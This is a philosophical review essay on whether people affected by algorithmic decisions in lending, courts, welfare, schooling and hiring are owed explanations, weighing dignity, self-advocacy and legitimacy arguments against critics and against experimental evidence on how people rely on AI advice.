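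Legal theorists have worked out in more detail what respect requires of a procedure. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, apply their theories to AI that assists judges. Some of these theorists, including Robert Summers and Jeremy Waldron, base procedural rights on dignity and hold that a procedure can wrong someone even if it reaches the right result. Waldron argues that a person before a court is an autonomous and responsible agent, whom the court should inform and consult about how it will establish the facts and apply the law. Metikoš and van Domselaar infer that litigants need an explanation of the software's output in their own case, because a general description of the software gives them little to argue with.

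These theories pass the same-outcomes test almost by definition, so they need independent support. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) points to supreme courts, which give reasons although nobody can appeal, and suggests that giving reasons may show even more respect there than elsewhere. The example doesn't fully separate respect from practical use, because the losing party can use the reasons to criticise the court in public.

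The same work mentions jurors, who do not have to explain their verdicts. Yet few people think a jury trial insults the defendant. A defender of dignity-based rights can answer that the defendant has heard the evidence and had a chance to dispute it before the jury. That seems a good answer, but it makes dignity depend more on disclosing the case against someone than on explaining why it succeeded. This answer supports the third lender, who raised the debts before deciding, better than it supports the first.

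### Cause or part

Colaner argues that explanations matter because they allow participation, provide knowledge or help people to develop. On Raz's definition, these reasons give explanations only instrumental value, because explanations are a way of getting something else. This holds even if participation or knowledge is good in itself.

Khalili objects on different grounds, arguing that the value of an explanation must depend on how people use it. An explanation that helps terrorists plan an attack is not good merely because it gives them more knowledge or a larger part in the decision. But this example doesn't rule out that explanations are valuable in themselves. Someone can think that pleasure is good in itself and still deny that a torturer's pleasure is good. Korsgaard's distinction leaves room for things we value as ends, but only under certain conditions.

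The usual reply to the charge that transparency has only derivative value is that giving people reasons is part of respecting them, not a cause of it. We can test this reply by imagining that the same information comes from someone else. If a friend who works for the second lender tells the applicant that the debts were the trouble, the applicant knows everything the first lender's letter would have said. If all that matters is knowing, or being able to interpret one's situation, the applicant then has no complaint left, and a letter from the lender was only one of several possible means. The arguments from knowledge fail this test, and so does most of the argument from cognitive agency. The argument from participation does somewhat better, because knowing what is at issue is a necessary part of taking part in a decision, as knowing the motion is part of debating it, although it doesn't matter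 who supplies the knowledge.

The applicant might still feel that the explanation should have come from the lender. Robinson (2022), in *AI and the Value of Explanations*, draws on the philosopher Seth Lazar to describe what could be missing. Refusing to explain a decision to someone it affects, even one as small as borrowing a colleague's mug, may amount to denying that one answers to them as a moral equal. A friend at dinner cannot answer to the applicant on the lender's behalf, and if respect consists in the lender doing so, nothing else could replace it.

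The reply works, but it changes the view. Explanation now has constitutive value, as a necessary part of respectful treatment, and may have little value apart from it. A lender that gave an applicant true reasons in order to humiliate them would deserve no credit for transparency, and neither would someone who briefed Khalili's terrorists. Calling explanation "intrinsically valuable" therefore overstates what remains of Colaner's position, but his main point against the instrumentalists still holds, as long as respect matters for more than its effects.

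An instrumentalist will dispute that condition, saying that respect is good because of how people feel and behave when they receive it. Some recent theories of procedural justice come close to this view. Their supporters emphasise that people form their sense of worth partly from how courts and officials treat them, though they also hold that respectful procedures are legitimate in themselves. Undiscovered lies are a better test, because the person deceived doesn't feel disrespected. If Hill is right that a kind lie can wrong someone who never finds out and would have acted the same way knowing the truth, at least some disrespect is bad apart from its effects.

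Robinson raises another doubt: answering to someone as an equal seems to require recognising them as one, and organisations have no minds. But organisations can clearly be disrespectful. A rule that separates people by race in a waiting room insults them whatever the receptionist feels, because the rule itself expresses contempt. A rule of giving reasons to the people an organisation refuses can presumably express respect in the same way.

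It is harder to say when respect requires giving reasons. Someone who turns down a second date has judged another person and disappointed them, but owes no explanation, and a full one might be cruel. Anyone who holds the constitutive view has to say why a lender is different. The reason may be that the lender invited applications and set the tests, or that lenders have power over people's lives. If it is their power, the argument is about legitimate power, and respect adds less to it than it seemed to.

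### Reasons that nobody had

If explanations matter as a way of being accountable to people, they have to give the reasons someone actually acted on. Graff (2025) argues in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* that current methods of explaining opaque models do not supply such reasons.

Graff considers two families of theories about what such an explanation is. On the first, it cites states of the decision-maker that cause its actions or dispose it to act. But acting for a reason involves taking something to count in favour of an action, and it is unclear how the states of an opaque model could amount to that. On the second, the explanation shows why the decision seemed good from the decision-maker's own perspective. This assumes that the decision-maker has recognisable concerns and beliefs, and that whoever gives the explanation can accurately say why it thought the decision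 right. Opaque models and the methods for explaining them do not meet these conditions. Graff thinks it is better to treat what these methods produce as something else, such as causal explanations, because people who take them for reasons may rely on them too much.

This counts against the view of Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), which Graff rejects. In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, they argue that a person can be responsible for a decision based on a system's recommendation only if an explanation of that recommendation is available, and they favour explanations that give reasons. Language models complicate the dispute because they can write reasons in ordinary prose. Metikoš and van Domselaar describe INACIA, a Brazilian system that uses a language model to sort cases by whether they have a basis in law and then to explain the result. Even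 if the explanation is well written, the considerations it mentions may not be the ones that produced the classification.

Some people who care about dignity could accept this without much regret. Metikoš and van Domselaar report an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that litigants contest the reasons in a judgment, not the upbringing or mood that may have led the judge to it. If so, a plausible approximation of how a model works might give litigants enough to argue with. This seems to concede too much because, as Metikoš and van Domselaar point out, it could let a court explain a discriminatory profiling system as free of bias while the system went on profiling people by ethnicity. Someone given that explanation could contest it, but they would be arguing about the stated reasons instead of the ethnic profiling.

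*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* also denies that people and AI systems are equally opaque. One difference is that a judge who gives a reason takes on a commitment, whereas a simplified imitation of a model does not commit the model to anything. Lawyers will quote the judge's reason in the next case, and the judge can either follow it or explain why not.

Downes, a commentator on technology, quotes an argument that takes Graff's kind of objection further. It holds that asking for reasons treats the source of a decision as a rational being, so asking an AI system for them is as misguided as asking a cloud why it rained. Unlike a cloud, however, an AI system is put to use by people. A lender, for example, chooses its model, decides which scores lead to a refusal and sends the refusal letter in its own name. If explanation matters as a way of being accountable to people, the lender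 owes it even though the model has no reasons of its own.

The lender could truthfully say that it refuses everyone who scores below a certain line because most such people fail to repay. For some decisions, an explanation like this is enough. A school that allocates its last places by lottery gives the losing families no reason that concerns their child, but it does not insult them if it is open about the lottery. A credit score is different because it is presented as a judgement about the applicant. If the lender tells applicants that they are a bad risk but cannot say what about them makes it so, they may well ask who made that judgement and why.

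Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, emphasize whether people can justify a decision over whether they can explain the model. A lender that cannot say why its model refused the van loan might still show that refusing was right, given the applicant's debts. That should satisfy someone who cares only about outcomes. It is less satisfying to someone who wants an answer from the lender, because a decision can be right even if the reasons behind it were bad. Robinson recalls John Stuart Mill's example of a person who saves a drowning man in the hope of a reward. The man is safe whatever the motive, but we may think less of the rescuer once we know it.

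Robinson considers current methods good enough for most dealings with banks, hospitals and governments, where people mainly need to understand and challenge decisions, but not for criminal sentencing or end-of-life care. The constitutive view suggests drawing the line by who makes the decision rather than by context. That fits Buijsman's proposal to allow opaque models as long as a person can explain the final decision without them. But a loan officer who looks through the file for a presentable reason after the model has already refused does not meet this standard, even if the resulting letter matches the first lender's word for word.

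## Transparency as a condition of legitimate power

If a lender owes applicants reasons because it has power over them, the duty of transparency applies only where one party has power over another. Some philosophers hold that openness is part of what makes such power rightful. They agree with instrumentalists that secrecy often leads to abuse, but add that power hidden from the people under it is defective even when nobody abuses it.

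Kate Vredenburgh and Seth Lazar have developed this idea in the most detail. Vredenburgh starts from what individuals need to look after their own interests, while Lazar starts from what a political community needs to govern itself.

### Informed self-advocacy

Vredenburgh opens *The Right to Explanation* with Kafka's novel *The Trial*. Josef K. wakes on his thirtieth birthday to find himself under arrest, and the officers do not know why. He goes through the whole criminal process without learning the charge or the rules, and officials execute him on the eve of his thirty-first birthday.

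Her real example comes from Washington, D.C., where in 2009 only 8 per cent of eighth-grade pupils were doing mathematics at the expected level. The city introduced IMPACT, a model for evaluating teachers, and used its results in deciding whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers could not find anyone to tell them why they had lost their jobs. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it could not explain.

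Vredenburgh argues that people in this position have a right to an explanation. She takes her account of rights from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who treats them as limits on decision-makers' discretion. Such a limit burdens the decision-maker and sometimes other people, so it needs a strong justification. It must protect a weighty interest that many people share and that is under threat, and it must do so better than the alternatives would. The burden must also be tolerable, meaning that nobody affected could reasonably reject the arrangement.

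The interest she has in mind is informed self-advocacy, which consists of three abilities. Representation is the ability to present one's interests and values to the people who make the rules. Agency is the ability to plan around the rules, for example by spending years gaining the qualifications for a post. Accountability is the ability to get mistakes and unfairness corrected. Planning depends on accountability, since there is little point in working towards a qualification if a clerical error could erase it and nobody would correct the error. Josef K. has none of these abilities. He had no say in the rules, could not have followed rules he did not know, and cannot answer a charge that nobody will state.

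Informed self-advocacy becomes important in hierarchies, where some people make the rules and apply them to others, and where knowledge is so scattered that those at the bottom often don't know the rules and those at the top often don't know whom the rules hurt. Vredenburgh limits the right to hierarchies that people cannot avoid, such as the state, or a private firm that distributes something people cannot realistically do without. She argues that such institutions are legitimate and fair only if the people under them can advocate for themselves. For example, most people accept that a punishment is legitimate only if the person punished had a chance to avoid it by obeying the rules.

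Vredenburgh argues that people need explanations to influence rules, contest decisions and plan. To influence a rule or contest a decision, they need to know what the rule is and the main reasons for thinking it appropriate. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission invited the public to comment on its plan to repeal "net neutrality". If it had asked only whether internet providers should treat all transmissions equally, many people would not have known what was at stake. To plan, people need to know what generally brings about the results that the rule rewards. A loan applicant, for example, would need to know what helps people repay loans and which of those things the lender looks at. The kind of explanation that the CJEU suggested concerns the model's output instead of the causes of repayment.

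Evidence of wrongdoing is not always enough for people to contest a decision, because they may also need to know the reason for it. Kyle Behm, who had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, applied for a number of service jobs in 2012 and 2013. All the applications involved personality tests, and every employer rejected him. Nobody explained the decisions to him, but when a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, his father, a retired lawyer, filed a complaint of discrimination. Vredenburgh asks what would have happened to applicants with the same score whose fathers were not lawyers. A person who learns that an employer rejected her because of her credit score probably does not know that the employer used it to measure trustworthiness, or that it is doubtful whether it measures that at all, so she cannot dispute the employer's reason.

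The last condition is cost, which leads Vredenburgh to change what the right contains. A simple explanation may leave out what matters, while a detailed one may be useless to anyone who cannot afford an expert. Tailoring each explanation to its recipient would help, but would overburden decision-makers. She therefore asks them for general descriptions of their rules, and wants people to have free help from experts and advocates in using these descriptions. Welfare caseworkers in Indiana used to give this kind of help. After the state automated its system, people received notices that cited a "failure to cooperate", and a state senator complained that they no longer had anyone to call who could tell them which signature was missing.

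Knowing a system's general rules can be enough to expose a mistake. An Australian program for detecting welfare overpayments assumed that people earned their income evenly across the year, so it sent false debt notices to people with seasonal work. Once campaigners publicised this method, recipients could correct the mistakes without knowing exactly how the program had handled their cases.

The proposal is weaker for models that nobody can read. Vredenburgh would sometimes accept simplified rules that are only roughly true of the model, though she recognises that these could give people an illusion of understanding. An applicant who follows a roughly true rule for two years may still be refused. In her view, an institution that distributes serious harms, or things to which people are entitled, may not use a procedure so opaque that people cannot learn how to comply. Looser explanations are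 acceptable for benefits, provided that they put competitors on an equal footing. The distinction between harms and benefits is not always clear. A job seems like a benefit to an applicant, but losing one is a harm to a teacher, so the Washington teachers would presumably have a claim to better explanations than applicants for their posts.

### Where the argument is instrumental

Much of this argument is about the usefulness of transparency. Vredenburgh calls explanations "necessary means" to self-advocacy, and accepts that someone who learns why they lost their benefits cannot get the decision overturned unless there is an appeals process. She also thinks it is sometimes better to reduce the need for explanations, for example by creating more routes to good positions, so that less depends on knowing the rules of any one route.

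She also claims that self-advocacy is a condition of legitimate punishment, whatever it does for accuracy. Suppose the court in *The Trial* convicted only people who really had broken its secret laws. Its verdicts would be accurate, but its punishments would still be illegitimate, because nobody could have avoided them by choosing to obey. An explanation therefore has instrumental value as a means to self-advocacy, which has constitutive value as part of legitimate rule.

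This makes the case of the two lenders harder to judge. The van applicant has nothing left to plan or contest, so the first lender's letter doesn't help with self-advocacy. But people can have a right even when it is of no use to them, just as someone who never intends to vote still has the right to vote. Vredenburgh treats credit as an entitlement, so she could say that the second lender violated the applicant's right to an explanation, even though that right exists because of what explanations do for applicants in general. An instrumentalist can similarly say that the second lender broke a useful rule, but will ask why anyone should regret a breach that did no harm.

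In the *Journal of Business Ethics*, Carlo Ludovico Cordasco and Carissa Véliz doubt that self-advocacy can support such a general right. They argue that an explanation helps self-advocacy only if it is true and others can check it. In open-ended decisions, where people have to discover the right criteria as they go, these requirements conflict with accuracy. For example, a committee choosing a research director may recognise the best candidate by qualities it had not thought to look for. If it had to justify every choice by criteria that outsiders could check, it might choose worse. This conflict affects human decisions as well as AI ones. They conclude that where people are owed a full explanation, they are owed it on grounds of legality, fairness and trust. Vredenburgh can accept much of this, since she already ties self-advocacy to fairness and allows looser explanations for benefits.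 But she would then have to rely more on her claims about legitimate institutions and less on how useful explanations are to the people who receive them.

### Being able to tell

Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, asks what the powerful owe to the whole community. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same in return. AI can concentrate this power. An individual once had to go through legislatures or courts to influence bail decisions across many American jurisdictions. Now the chief executive of Northpointe, which designed COMPAS, could do so by telling engineers to use a different definition of fairness.

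Lazar argues that using power for good ends is not enough. Those in power must also keep to proper limits and procedures, which he calls procedural legitimacy, and they must have authority, the right to be in charge. He thinks this right comes from authorisation by the people under them, typically through democratic processes. From these two standards he derives a publicity requirement, which is that reasonably competent members of the community must be able to determine that those in power meet both.

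One reason to require transparency is that nobody can enforce limits on power without seeing whether officials respect them. Instrumentalists would agree. Lazar goes further and claims that legitimacy and authority partly consist in publicity. He imagines officials who treat like cases alike and never exceed their powers, but act in secret. One purpose of limiting power is to keep people equal, because citizens who can hold officials to the rules have power over them in return. Lazar thinks that relations between people depend partly on how those people understand them, and concludes that people who cannot tell whether they are being treated as equals are not equals.

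That conclusion may be too quick. Suppose an employer pays men and women the same but forbids everyone to discuss their pay. The women have equal pay whether or not they can tell, but they cannot insist on it, so they have it only for as long as the employer chooses. If secret government is wrong for the same reason, citizens' ignorance matters because it prevents them from controlling their officials. This claim is more modest than Lazar's, but it still supports his conclusion that good behaviour in secret is not enough.

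In his argument about authority, Lazar imagines a town that appoints a thousand special constables to deal with litter. A computer picks them at random and notifies them, and nobody keeps a record. The next day one of them orders you to pick up some litter that you did not drop. A genuine constable's order would give you a reason to obey, but you cannot tell whether this constable is genuine. Lazar thinks the town has tried to give these people authority and failed. If nobody in the town could ever distinguish a constable from an impostor, it is hard to see what the constable's authority consists of. An objector might say that the constables have authority but cannot prove it, like a police officer who has left her badge at home. But a call to the station would confirm who the officer is, whereas the town has no record of its constables to check.

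Because the duty is owed mainly to the community, Lazar does not require an explanation of every decision. The powerful must be able to provide explanations if called on, and it may be enough to explain how a whole system works. His view is therefore easier to test on two tax offices than on two lenders. Both offices use a program that selects exactly the right tax returns for inspection, and neither gives taxpayers reasons. One office can show parliament which rule the program applies, what data it uses and who approved it, while the other could not show this to anyone. Every taxpayer gets the same treatment from both offices, but on Lazar's view only the first exercises power legitimately.

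Lazar supports this with a comparison to personal life. Someone who bases every decision on a horoscope may be lucky and do very well. Another person makes the same choices but understands why they are right. Lazar thinks the second person is more self-determining, and that a community which relies on models nobody understands resembles the first. The comparison works best for decisions that officials make in the community's name. It works less well when a community deliberately adopts a well-tested method that it does not understand, because the community, unlike the believer in horoscopes, has at least chosen its method for a reason.

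He uses the last point to answer the view that reliability can replace explanation. Patients reasonably accept a treatment that works for unknown reasons, because trials can verify that it works and doctors generally want what their patients want. Many uses of AI to predict human behaviour lack one or both of these safeguards. He also thinks that even known accuracy cannot fully justify a system, just as wisdom cannot fully justify a dictator.

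### Private power

Lazar applies this argument to companies as well as governments, but the standards he sets depend on the terms on which a company holds power. Some companies, like most firms in a market, merely have our permission to exercise it. They must be able to show that they are authorised, but may not have to meet the full standards of procedural legitimacy. Others govern on our behalf. For instance, states rely on online platforms to enforce copyright and some laws against hate speech, and platforms also make rules for matters that no law covers. Lazar holds them to much the same standards as a public agency doing the same work. He thinks platforms predictably remove more material than copyright law requires, to limit their costs and legal risks, and so rewrite the law without authority. Explanations are necessary to reveal this.

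Lazar doubts that users' agreement to the terms, which platforms might cite in their defense, counts for much when the alternative is to opt out of digital life altogether. One user's agreement also cannot bind others, but the data that user shares may allow a company to draw conclusions about people who never agreed.

The van lender falls on the less demanding side of Lazar's division because it lends money with the community's permission and does not govern anyone on the community's behalf. Lazar could therefore find nothing wrong with the second lender's letter, provided the lender could show that it was authorised and met any other standards that apply. Vredenburgh, who considers some private institutions unavoidable, gives the applicant a direct claim against the lender. The two arguments are compatible, and Lazar calls hers complementary to his, but they would support different laws.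 Her argument supports letters to applicants, while a good inspector could often satisfy his. For example, he says armed forces should explain their use of AI to the public's representatives in secure settings, not to the adversaries it affects.

### Self-government

Loi and Spielkamp reach a similar conclusion from a theory of democracy. In their example, a company supplies a public authority with software that influences important decisions about citizens, but the officials do not understand how it works. The company's chief executive is a better social thinker than anyone in government and has built in sounder principles than the officials asked for, so the community is better off. Loi and Spielkamp call this a benign technocracy. They say it is not a form of self-government, just as an unelected government is not, even if it promotes people's welfare better than an elected one would.

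The citizens in the example neither know the principles nor chose them, and these are separate faults. If the chief executive published the principles but refused to change them, the arrangement would be transparent but still not democratic, so transparency is not enough for self-government. It does seem to be part of self-government, though, because people who approve a policy without being able to find out what it is have not really chosen it. No easier method could replace the information here.

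On this theory, citizens are entitled to hold authorities to account even if they never do so and nothing would improve if they did. This entitlement depends on self-government being good in itself, which anyone who values democracy only for its results will deny. Loi and Spielkamp also admit that the principle may seem unpersuasive if the public lacks the interest or skill to take part in the debates that transparency is supposed to make possible.

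### Dependence on experts

Zeynep Pamuk shares the democratic aim but thinks the usual kinds of transparency can work against it. Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* looks at how explanations change the balance of power between citizens, officials and AI experts.

Counterfactual explanations tell people what would have to change for them to get a different result. This gives people a new ability, but it can also give the state more control over how they live. Suppose a program judges that a child is at risk, and the parents learn that they could keep the child by giving up alcohol or moving to a new home. They can hardly refuse, and they cannot question whether the advice makes sense. The explanation also places the fault with the parents. A human official could make the same demands, but the parents could at least argue with the official.

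Pamuk's other example is "Catch and Revoke", a policy that the US State Department announced in March 2025. Under it, the department uses an AI tool to search foreign students' social media for support for terrorist groups and revokes visas on that basis. If the department told students which phrases had put their visas at risk, they could protect their visas by censoring themselves, but they would learn nothing about whether the policy was justified.

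Disclosing a model's technical details creates a different dependence, on experts. Most citizens cannot interpret the details, and officials often cannot either, and the experts they rely on may work for the company that built the model. These experts decide what to emphasise and what counts as bias. Pamuk thinks such disclosure can still expose errors, but that it needs other institutions to keep the experts in check.

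The Allegheny Family Screening Tool shows how this can happen even with good intentions. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, it scores the risk to children reported to the authorities. The county published much of its data and methods, and commissioned outside evaluations. The designers reported that the tool reduced racial bias, and a commissioned evaluation found no significant bias. But other researchers found racial disparities in the predictions, and found that staff had reduced their effect by distrusting the tool. Pamuk complains that the debate stayed among academics, and that officials never justified their aims in a forum accessible to the affected families.

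Pamuk proposes "system-level justifications", in which officials defend what a system is meant to achieve, the trade-offs they accepted and how it affects different groups. The model case comes from Britain, where the pandemic stopped pupils from taking their A-level exams in 2020 and an algorithm predicted their grades, partly from each school's past results. Almost 40 per cent of pupils received lower grades than they expected, and good pupils at large state schools suffered most. The government explained that it had wanted to limit grade inflation and keep grades in line with past averages. This let the public trace the unfair results to particular choices. Protests followed, and two senior officials resigned.

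Pamuk uses this case against Lazar. The education secretary had authorised the algorithm, it followed rules, and it did not discriminate on any legally prohibited ground, so it met Lazar's criteria, yet the public rightly rejected it. Lazar can fairly reply that he never claimed procedural legitimacy and authority were enough to justify power, which must also serve good ends. He also wants officials to put the value judgements hidden in a system on public record so that people can object to them, which is close to what Pamuk asks for. Her criticism has more force against Vredenburgh, whose explanations help individuals deal with a system's rules. A pupil who understood exactly how the algorithm reached her grade might still not have seen how it was affecting state schools. Vredenburgh's free experts could have noticed the pattern, but only by comparing many pupils' results.

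### Whether there is such a right

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) make the most direct challenge in *No right to an explanation*. They deny that people have a right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. They consider three versions of the right: a right to have a particular bureaucratic decision explained, a right based on the idea that citizens owe one another public reasons, and a right to a higher-level explanation of an entire system. They argue that such a right is superfluous, impossible to obtain or not the best way to secure the goods its defenders care about.

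A right to explanation would be unnecessary if other protections already achieved its purpose. Laws against discrimination, for example, prohibit biased lending whether or not lenders explain their decisions. Reuben Binns answers a similar objection in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*. He argues that legislators cannot foresee every way a system will develop, and that it may not be obvious that a system is likely to break the law until the decision-maker has to account for it. Vredenburgh can add that protections work together, since an appeals process does little for people who do not know whether to appeal. The law also does not yet provide explanations everywhere. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Colorado re-enacted its law on consequential decisions in May 2026, but the law does not take effect until 2027. Lazar can accept the objection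 more easily, because if citizens can already tell that they are governed legitimately, the publicity requirement has been met and nothing more is owed.

If nobody understands a model, nobody can explain its decisions. Lazar can reply that officials don't need to understand how a network works inside to say who authorised it, what data they trained it on and which rule they meant it to apply. This would give him much of what he asks for, but he also wants to know whether a system reached its decisions for the right reasons, which is harder to establish. Vredenburgh would accept approximate rules in some cases and forbid opaque systems in others. Both can point out that an institution chose its model, so if it can't explain a decision to imprison someone, it could have used a method that it can explain. But the explainable method may make more mistakes, and the people harmed by them would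 also have a complaint.

In *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale had already argued that explanations are not the best way to deal with bad decisions, because a right to explanation leaves individuals to challenge those decisions themselves. Few people have used their existing right to ask what data organisations hold about them, and an explanation often comes too late to help the person who receives it. It may also fail to show that a system is biased.

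This objection is a serious threat to Vredenburgh's argument because explanations would fail her own test of necessity for rights if audits or better-designed systems protected people's interests more effectively. Her free advocates are a good answer to the complaint about burdens, but they also raise doubts about how much the explanation contributes, since an advocate with access to audit results might win a case whose details the client never understands. Vredenburgh has to insist that people's own ability to plan and argue matters, and not only the results that others obtain for them. Her argument then depends mostly on its non-instrumental part.

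The objection is less effective against Lazar because it assumes that transparency is separate from the good it serves. If legitimacy partly consists in people being able to tell how power is used, power cannot be fully legitimate without that ability. Critics therefore need to dispute this account of legitimacy or show that audits make power public enough. Lazar could accept the second option if the auditors answer to the public's representatives.

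### The comparison with science

Karlan and Kugelberg also argue that defenders of the right unfairly single out automated decisions, because we do not demand as much justification in similar areas of social and natural science policy. For example, a government may approve a drug even though nobody knows how it works, or set economic policy using a model that few citizens could follow. Hardly anyone thinks this violates their rights.

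Vredenburgh can reply that she does not single out algorithms, because she applies the same standard to any unavoidable hierarchy, including the bureaucracy that Josef K. faces. She cites the American requirement that agencies give reasons for the rules they propose, which already covers much science-based policy. Lazar can say that a regulator that does not know how a drug works can still explain its approval by citing the trials and its legal powers.

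Officials can sometimes defend an opaque model as they would an unexplained drug, by pointing to its test results. They can do this for a model that forecasts floods, for example. But a model that decides who receives a benefit also applies a rule about who deserves or qualifies for it, which an unexplained drug does not. Citizens cannot learn from an accuracy test whether the model's rule is the one their legislature chose. The comparison with science does seem to show that opacity is not objectionable merely because a government uses the system.

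Karlan and Kugelberg concede that an explanation is sometimes the only way to secure an important good, such as catching an unjustified decision about one person. They think these cases are too rare and scattered to support something as weighty as a right. But rarity alone doesn't rule out a right, because we give every defendant the right to appeal even though most convictions may be sound. The rare cases are also hard to identify in advance, because we would need the explanations to identify them. A stronger form of the objection is that if explaining every decision is expensive and seldom helps, people could reasonably prefer to spend the money on audits. Vredenburgh's general rules are cheaper than individual explanations, but less likely to catch a single unjustified decision.

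### Whether opacity is itself the wrong

A second critic, Volkov (2025), responds in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* to John Danaher's argument that "algocracy", or rule by algorithms, would be illegitimate because its decisions are opaque. Volkov argues that opacity makes government illegitimate only because it leads to further violations of the public's rights and of obligations towards the public. Algorithms do not seem to have such obligations in the relevant sense, as human rulers do, so the standards we apply to human governments do not apply to algorithms with quite the same force. On this view, anyone who thinks that rule by algorithms would be illegitimate needs a new argument.

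Vredenburgh can easily accept the first half of this. She objects to opacity because it threatens people's ability to look after their interests, and she can count the loss of that ability as the further violation. Lazar cannot accept it as easily, because he thinks a community that can't tell how it is governed has already lost something, before any official mistreats anyone.

The District Court of The Hague ruled against an algorithmic system for detecting welfare fraud, holding that its interference with private life was not transparent or foreseeable enough and so violated the European Convention on Human Rights. *The contractual vacuum*, a study of how governments buy AI, takes the ruling to show that opacity can itself be a failure of legality. Volkov could rightly answer that the court still had to rely on the right to private life. But the interference was unlawful because it was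 not transparent enough, not because the secrecy had made some later harm possible. Opacity seems to have been part of the wrong, although it would not have been a wrong if the system had left people's private lives alone.

Lazar and Vredenburgh can both resist the second half of Volkov's argument. Although an algorithm has no obligations, the officials who install it and enforce its decisions do, and they keep those obligations when they delegate the work. This reply covers every system that the Washington teachers, the Dutch claimants or the British pupils faced. It would not cover an algocracy in which no human was in charge. Lazar could still object that nobody had authorised such a system, or that the people could no longer withdraw their authorisation. But if they had knowingly voted for it and could vote it out, his only remaining objection would be that they could not understand the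 decisions made in their name.

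## Whether explanations and disclosure deliver what is claimed for them

Lazar's argument about legitimate power could hold even if explanations rarely helped anyone, but the instrumental case could not. Instrumentalists want explanations mainly to help people catch errors, and disclosure mainly to help people trust the right organisations and keep those organisations honest. Researchers have tested the claim about errors much more thoroughly than the claims about disclosure.

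### Accurate models and poor decisions

Many of the experiments use the same task, spotting fake hotel reviews. *Dissenting Explanations* (2023) describes a standard set of 1,600 short reviews of hotels in Chicago. Half are real and come from TripAdvisor. Crowd workers who had seen only each hotel's name and website wrote the other half. The task suits experiments because it needs no expertise and every review has a known right answer. People are bad at it, though. In one earlier study they got at most 62 per cent right on their own, when guessing would have got them 50, while a simple statistical model got about 87 per cent.

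Max Schemmer and colleagues gave people a task of this kind in 2023. Participants judged each review alone, then could change their answer after seeing the answer of a system that was 86 per cent accurate. They earned extra money for correct answers. According to Buijsman, they were right 55.5 per cent of the time without the system and 53.9 per cent of the time with it. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer in 72 per cent of cases, which helps explain why such an accurate system did so little good. Keeping an answer can't lower a score, so it doesn't explain the fall of 1.6 points, but a fall that small may be due to chance.

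Fabrizio Dell'Acqua found the opposite fault in 2022. He had 181 professional recruiters evaluate 44 job candidates with help from an AI system. Recruiters with an 85 per cent accurate system did worse overall than those with a 75 per cent accurate one. They also spent less time on the task and clicked less, which suggests that they had stopped checking. The more experienced recruiters tended to think for themselves, which helped them when they had the weaker system and hurt them when they had the better one, but they could not see which one they had.

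In another experiment, 758 management consultants worked on business problems, some of them with GPT-4, a 2023 language model, which lacked some of the context it needed. The answers of those who used it were 23 per cent worse than those of consultants working alone. The drop was 29 per cent for users who had received a short training session on GPT-4, compared with 16 per cent for those who had not. Buijsman suspects that the trained consultants copied its output more readily.

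These results are evidence against the view that an accurate model guarantees good decisions. They don't show that explanations would help, because none of the comparisons was between people who received an explanation and people who didn't. The recruiters might have done better with explanations, but they might also have done better if they had been required to write down their own opinion first.

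### Experiments that vary the explanation

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested explanations in a series of experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The researchers varied how many features of an apartment the model used, and whether participants saw the weight it gave to each feature or only its prediction. The predictions stayed the same.

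Participants who saw the workings of a model with few features were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow it more closely when that would have helped. They were also worse at noticing the model's large mistakes, apparently because the extra figures distracted them from what was odd about the apartment.

This result is awkward for Buijsman, who thinks the usual explanations fail because they don't give people real understanding of the system. He cites studies in which explanations improved neither people's decisions nor their predictions of what the system would do. In the apartment experiments, people did get better at predicting the model, but their decisions still did not improve. Buijsman could reply that someone can know how a model adds up its figures without knowing when the total will be wrong. That seems right, but it means explanations must give people a deeper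 understanding than they need to predict the model.

Recent experiments often use language models, which can write a fluent explanation for almost any answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) combined a think-aloud study with a large controlled experiment. According to the summary in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), explanations alone made people rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model cited sources, or when its explanation was inconsistent.

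The effect of inconsistencies is a little worrying because it means people caught errors partly through flaws in the explanation. Similarly, some participants in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) said they used logical fallacies in the explanations to judge how reliable the system's decision was. If models improve at writing explanations faster than they improve at being right, their explanations will contain fewer of these clues, and their remaining errors will be harder to spot.

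Other recent results are more encouraging. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested a system that draws on several kinds of data. Some participants saw a single combined recommendation, and others saw a separate recommendation for each kind of data. Half of each group also received plain-language explanations. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with combined recommendations and by 3.8 points with separate ones. Separate recommendations made people measurably less likely to override the system when it was wrong, but explanations did not.

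A gain of this size could arise without people getting better at telling good advice from bad. Suppose a system is right in 80 of 100 cases, and people follow it 70 per cent of the time whether it is right or wrong. They correctly follow it in 56 cases and correctly override it in 6, which makes 62. If explanations make people more compliant, so that they follow it 75 per cent of the time, they correctly follow it in 60 cases and correctly override it in 5, which makes 65. Appropriate reliance has risen by three points, although people are no better at recognising mistakes. The experiment can't rule this out, because the effect of explanations on how often people followed advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice.

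*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates two kinds of loss. One comes from following a model too often or too rarely overall, and the other from failing to tell when the model is the better judge and when the person is. The paper applies this distinction to an experiment with hotel reviews in which some people saw heatmaps highlighting the words that most influenced the model, and others learned how accurate the model was. The two groups lost about the same amount from relying on the model too often or too rarely. But people who knew its accuracy were better at telling when to rely on it, presumably because a heatmap doesn't show how often the model is right. In this experiment, disclosing a single figure was more useful than explaining each answer.

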